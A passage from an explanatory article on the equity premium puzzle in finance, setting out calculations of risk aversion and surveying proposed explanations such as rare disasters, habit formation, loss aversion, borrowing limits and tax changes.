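The 0.35% figure therefore depends heavily on the limit on the risk-free rate. Without that limit, a γ of 10 gives a premium of 1.4%, four times as large. In the simpler version, a rate of 4% or less requires a γ either below about 2.5, even if people are perfectly patient, or above about 25. The premium is at most 0.33% in the lower range but above 3% in the upper one, so the limit of 10 on γ matters too. Dropping only the limit on the rate does not solve the puzzle, because 1.4% is still far below 6.2%, and the risk-free rate would be 12.7%, far above the American rate.

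The risk-free rate is so high because consumption grows. People expect to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will be worth less to them, so they save only if the return is high. With power utility, this effect strengthens as γ rises, but eventually fear of bad years makes people save enough that the rate falls again. A γ of about 48 matches both the premium and the risk-free rate, but only if people value next year's utility at 0.55 of this year's. Someone with that γ and $100,000 would pay about $49,300 to avoid the $50,000 coin flip. The match is also fragile, since the risk-free rate would be about 9% if γ were lower by 2 and about −8% if it were higher by 2.

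One objection is that shares are much riskier than a claim on everything the economy produces. Mehra and Prescott tested a version of their model in which companies commit 90% of expected output to other payments, such as wages, and shareholders bear all the risk. The premium rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. The test is limited because companies fixed the payments only one year ahead, and share prices still moved in proportion to output.

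A better answer uses the actual volatility of stocks. The premium divided by its standard deviation, called the Sharpe ratio, was 6.18 ÷ 16.67, or 0.37. According to the covariance rule, this should equal the product of γ, the standard deviation of consumption growth, and the correlation between stocks and consumption. γ must then be about 10 if the correlation is perfect, and about 26 if it is 0.4. Lars Hansen and Ravi Jagannathan developed a general test from similar reasoning in 1991.

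If the true premium was only 3% and the rest of the measured premium was luck, these figures fall to 5 and 12.5. Luck could account for a good part of the puzzle, but 3% is near the bottom of the range consistent with sampling error. Direct estimates of γ average between about 1 and 7 after correction for publication bias. In Mehra's version, values in that range give a premium of at most 1 percentage point.

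### Explanations based on hidden or uneven risks

The model may leave out the risks that people fear most. Thomas Rietz added rare disasters to it in 1988. If consumption has a 1% chance each year of falling by 25%, and γ is 10, a dollar after the disaster is worth 0.75⁻¹⁰, or about 18 times as much as a dollar today. Because shares lose value in the disaster, the premium rises by about 4 points. Fear of a disaster also makes people save more, which lowers the risk-free rate.

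Mehra objects that the United States had not had such a fall in a century of data. This is weak evidence, since a disaster with a 1% chance each year would not occur at all in 37% of centuries. He also objects that real interest rates should have fallen when people feared disaster more, for example before the Cuban missile crisis, but did not. To explain the premium, disasters must also hurt shares much more than safe assets. But governments in crisis often let inflation destroy the value of their debts, as Germany did after the First World War, when bondholders lost almost everything.

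A second possibility, proposed by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron in 2004, is that consumption growth has slow, lasting swings. If growth is 1.3% instead of 1.8% for 20 years, consumption will be 9% lower at the end. News of such a change would reduce share prices immediately, and people who dislike long-run uncertainty would require a premium for that risk. These swings are hard to detect, because when yearly growth has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, it takes about 50 years of data just to get the standard error of average growth down to half a point.

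Average consumption also hides differences between people. Income losses that people cannot insure against raise the premium if those losses get worse in bad times. George Constantinides and Darrell Duffie showed in 1996 that this effect can make the premium high. The losses must be lasting, because people can cover temporary ones from savings. Mehra doubts whether incomes vary enough for this explanation to work with modest risk aversion.

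Another model, by Mehra, Constantinides and John Donaldson, explains the premium by investors' ages. Young people's future consumption depends mostly on their wages, so shares would add little to their risk. But they have little money and cannot borrow against future earnings to buy shares. That leaves the shares to middle-aged people, who require a high premium because they will soon live off their investments. If the young could borrow freely, the premium would shrink, but the risk-free rate would rise, and the model would no longer explain why that rate is so low.

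### Explanations based on stronger reactions to risk

Small changes in consumption may matter more to people than power utility allows. In habit models, people compare their consumption with what they are used to. Suppose someone consumes $100,000, is used to $80,000 and gets utility only from the difference. A 3.6% fall in consumption then removes 18% of that difference. If they have a γ of 2 for the difference, they are as averse to consumption risk as someone with power utility and a γ of 10.

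In John Campbell and John Cochrane's 1999 version, people become more risk-averse in recessions, when consumption falls close to the habit. This version fits data on both consumption and share prices, and it could explain why Damodaran's implied premium almost doubled in 2008. Mehra objects that habits only give a reason for very high risk aversion without removing the need for it, and that nobody has shown that people's risk aversion varies so much.

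With first-order risk aversion, the premium depends on the standard deviation of consumption growth, which is 0.036, instead of its variance, which is only 0.0013. *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle* (Epstein and Zin, 1990) built this into a model through decision weights. In its main example, people give a weight of 0.71 to a bad outcome that has a probability of one half. Uncertain growth that averages 1.8% is then worth the same to them as certain growth of 0.3%. The model produced a premium of 1.6% and a risk-free rate of 2.6%.

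They also calculated what people with wealth of $75,000 would pay to avoid a fair coin flip.

| Fair flip for | γ = 2 | γ = 30 | Decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $0.83 | $12 | $104 |
| $2,500 | $83 | $1,091 | $1,036 |
| $25,000 | $8,333 | $23,791 | $10,355 |

The risk in the middle row is about as large as the yearly risk in total consumption. For a risk of that size, the decision weights make people about as cautious as a γ of 30 does, but without making them extremely cautious about large risks. The $104 payment in the first row still seems too high, as Epstein and Zin acknowledge. They call their model a partial solution because its premium of roughly 2% is about a third of the historical one. The model also leaves out background risks, and including them would weaken first-order risk aversion.

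Loss aversion could have a larger effect if people check their investments often. In the earlier example, stocks returned 23% or −13% a year with equal probability, a safe asset returned nothing, and an investor who counted losses double bought no stocks. If the same investor checks only after two years, the possible results are a gain of 51%, a gain of 7% and a loss of 24%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Weighted by probability, the gains total 16% and the doubled loss is 12%, so the investor buys stocks. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler argued in 1995 that the historical premium fits loss-averse investors who evaluate their portfolios about once a year.

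A year is a natural interval for investors to judge their results, since they file taxes and receive reports annually. But Benartzi and Thaler inferred the interval from the premium, so their explanation is circular without separate evidence of how often investors judge their results. The explanation also holds only if investors who check less often, such as endowments, don't buy enough shares to remove the premium.

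Investors may also demand extra return because they don't know the probabilities. Fan, He and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*, study people who are unsure of the economy's average growth rate and give extra weight to the worst case. With realistic settings, more ambiguity raises the premium and lowers the risk-free rate, as the puzzle requires. But even with very strong ambiguity aversion, the model matches the historical premium only with a γ above 20, and its share prices vary much less than real ones. Fan, He and Wu also prove that prices would be the same if people saw no ambiguity and were simply pessimistic about growth, so prices alone cannot distinguish ambiguity aversion from pessimism.

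In *Short-Horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium*, Londoño (2026) objects that models of habits, long-run growth risk and income differences all depend on something that researchers cannot observe or can barely estimate. His own model assumes that people care about their consumption relative to society's total wealth, which includes the value of future earnings. The reward for risk depends on how much total wealth varies, rather than consumption. A Sharpe ratio of 0.37 would require total wealth to vary by at least 37% a year, about twice as much as the stock market. Londoño argues that this is plausible if households discount their future earnings at roughly the interest rate on unsecured loans. However, the variation in total wealth is also hard to observe.

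### Explanations other than risk

The premium investors earned may be higher than the one they required. If they were too pessimistic about growth for most of the twentieth century, shares were cheap and returned more than buyers expected. A surprise that raises share prices has the same effect, and Ellen McGrattan and Prescott argue that the fall in dividend taxes after the Second World War was one. In their example, a tax that falls from 50% to zero over 40 years doubles the value of shares, which adds about 1.8 percentage points to the yearly return. Mehra notes that the size of the effect depends on the tax rate of the investors who set share prices, and nobody knows who they are. By his calculation, the theory also predicts a real return of only about 4% a year once tax rates stop falling, but in the decade after 2011 share prices rose by much more than that, even without dividends.

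Some of the premium may also come from the convenience of Treasury bills. They are almost as useful as cash, so people may accept a low return on them. Long-term government bonds are less convenient, yet in Dimson and colleagues' data they returned only 1.1 percentage points more than bills. Convenience therefore probably explains no more than about one point of the premium.

Mehra and Prescott concluded in 2003 that the premium is not mainly a reward for risk, unless people are implausibly risk-averse. They thought borrowing limits and taxes were more likely causes of the high premium after the war. Mehra repeated at the 2021 forum that only about 1 percentage point rewards investors for risk they cannot diversify away. But that figure is the most that one model can explain with risk aversion (γ) of up to 10. If disasters, lasting income losses or first-order risk aversion matter, the reward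 for risk is larger, and the rest of the premium is not evidence of some other cause.

Mehra also presented evidence against the idea that the premium comes from investors' mistaken beliefs. Small companies' shares returned 8.3 percentage points a year more than large companies' from 1927 to 1979. After researchers published this pattern around 1980, the difference fell to an average of 0.4 points from 1980 to 2020. The equity premium has been well known for just as long, yet it averaged 8.1% from 1980 to 2020, compared with 6.2% from 1889 to 1978. If the premium came from a simple mistake, investors who learned of it should have bought more shares until it shrank. Mehra regards its persistence as consistent with a reward for risk. The persistence is also consistent with borrowing limits, since knowing about the premium does not help a young person borrow money to buy shares.
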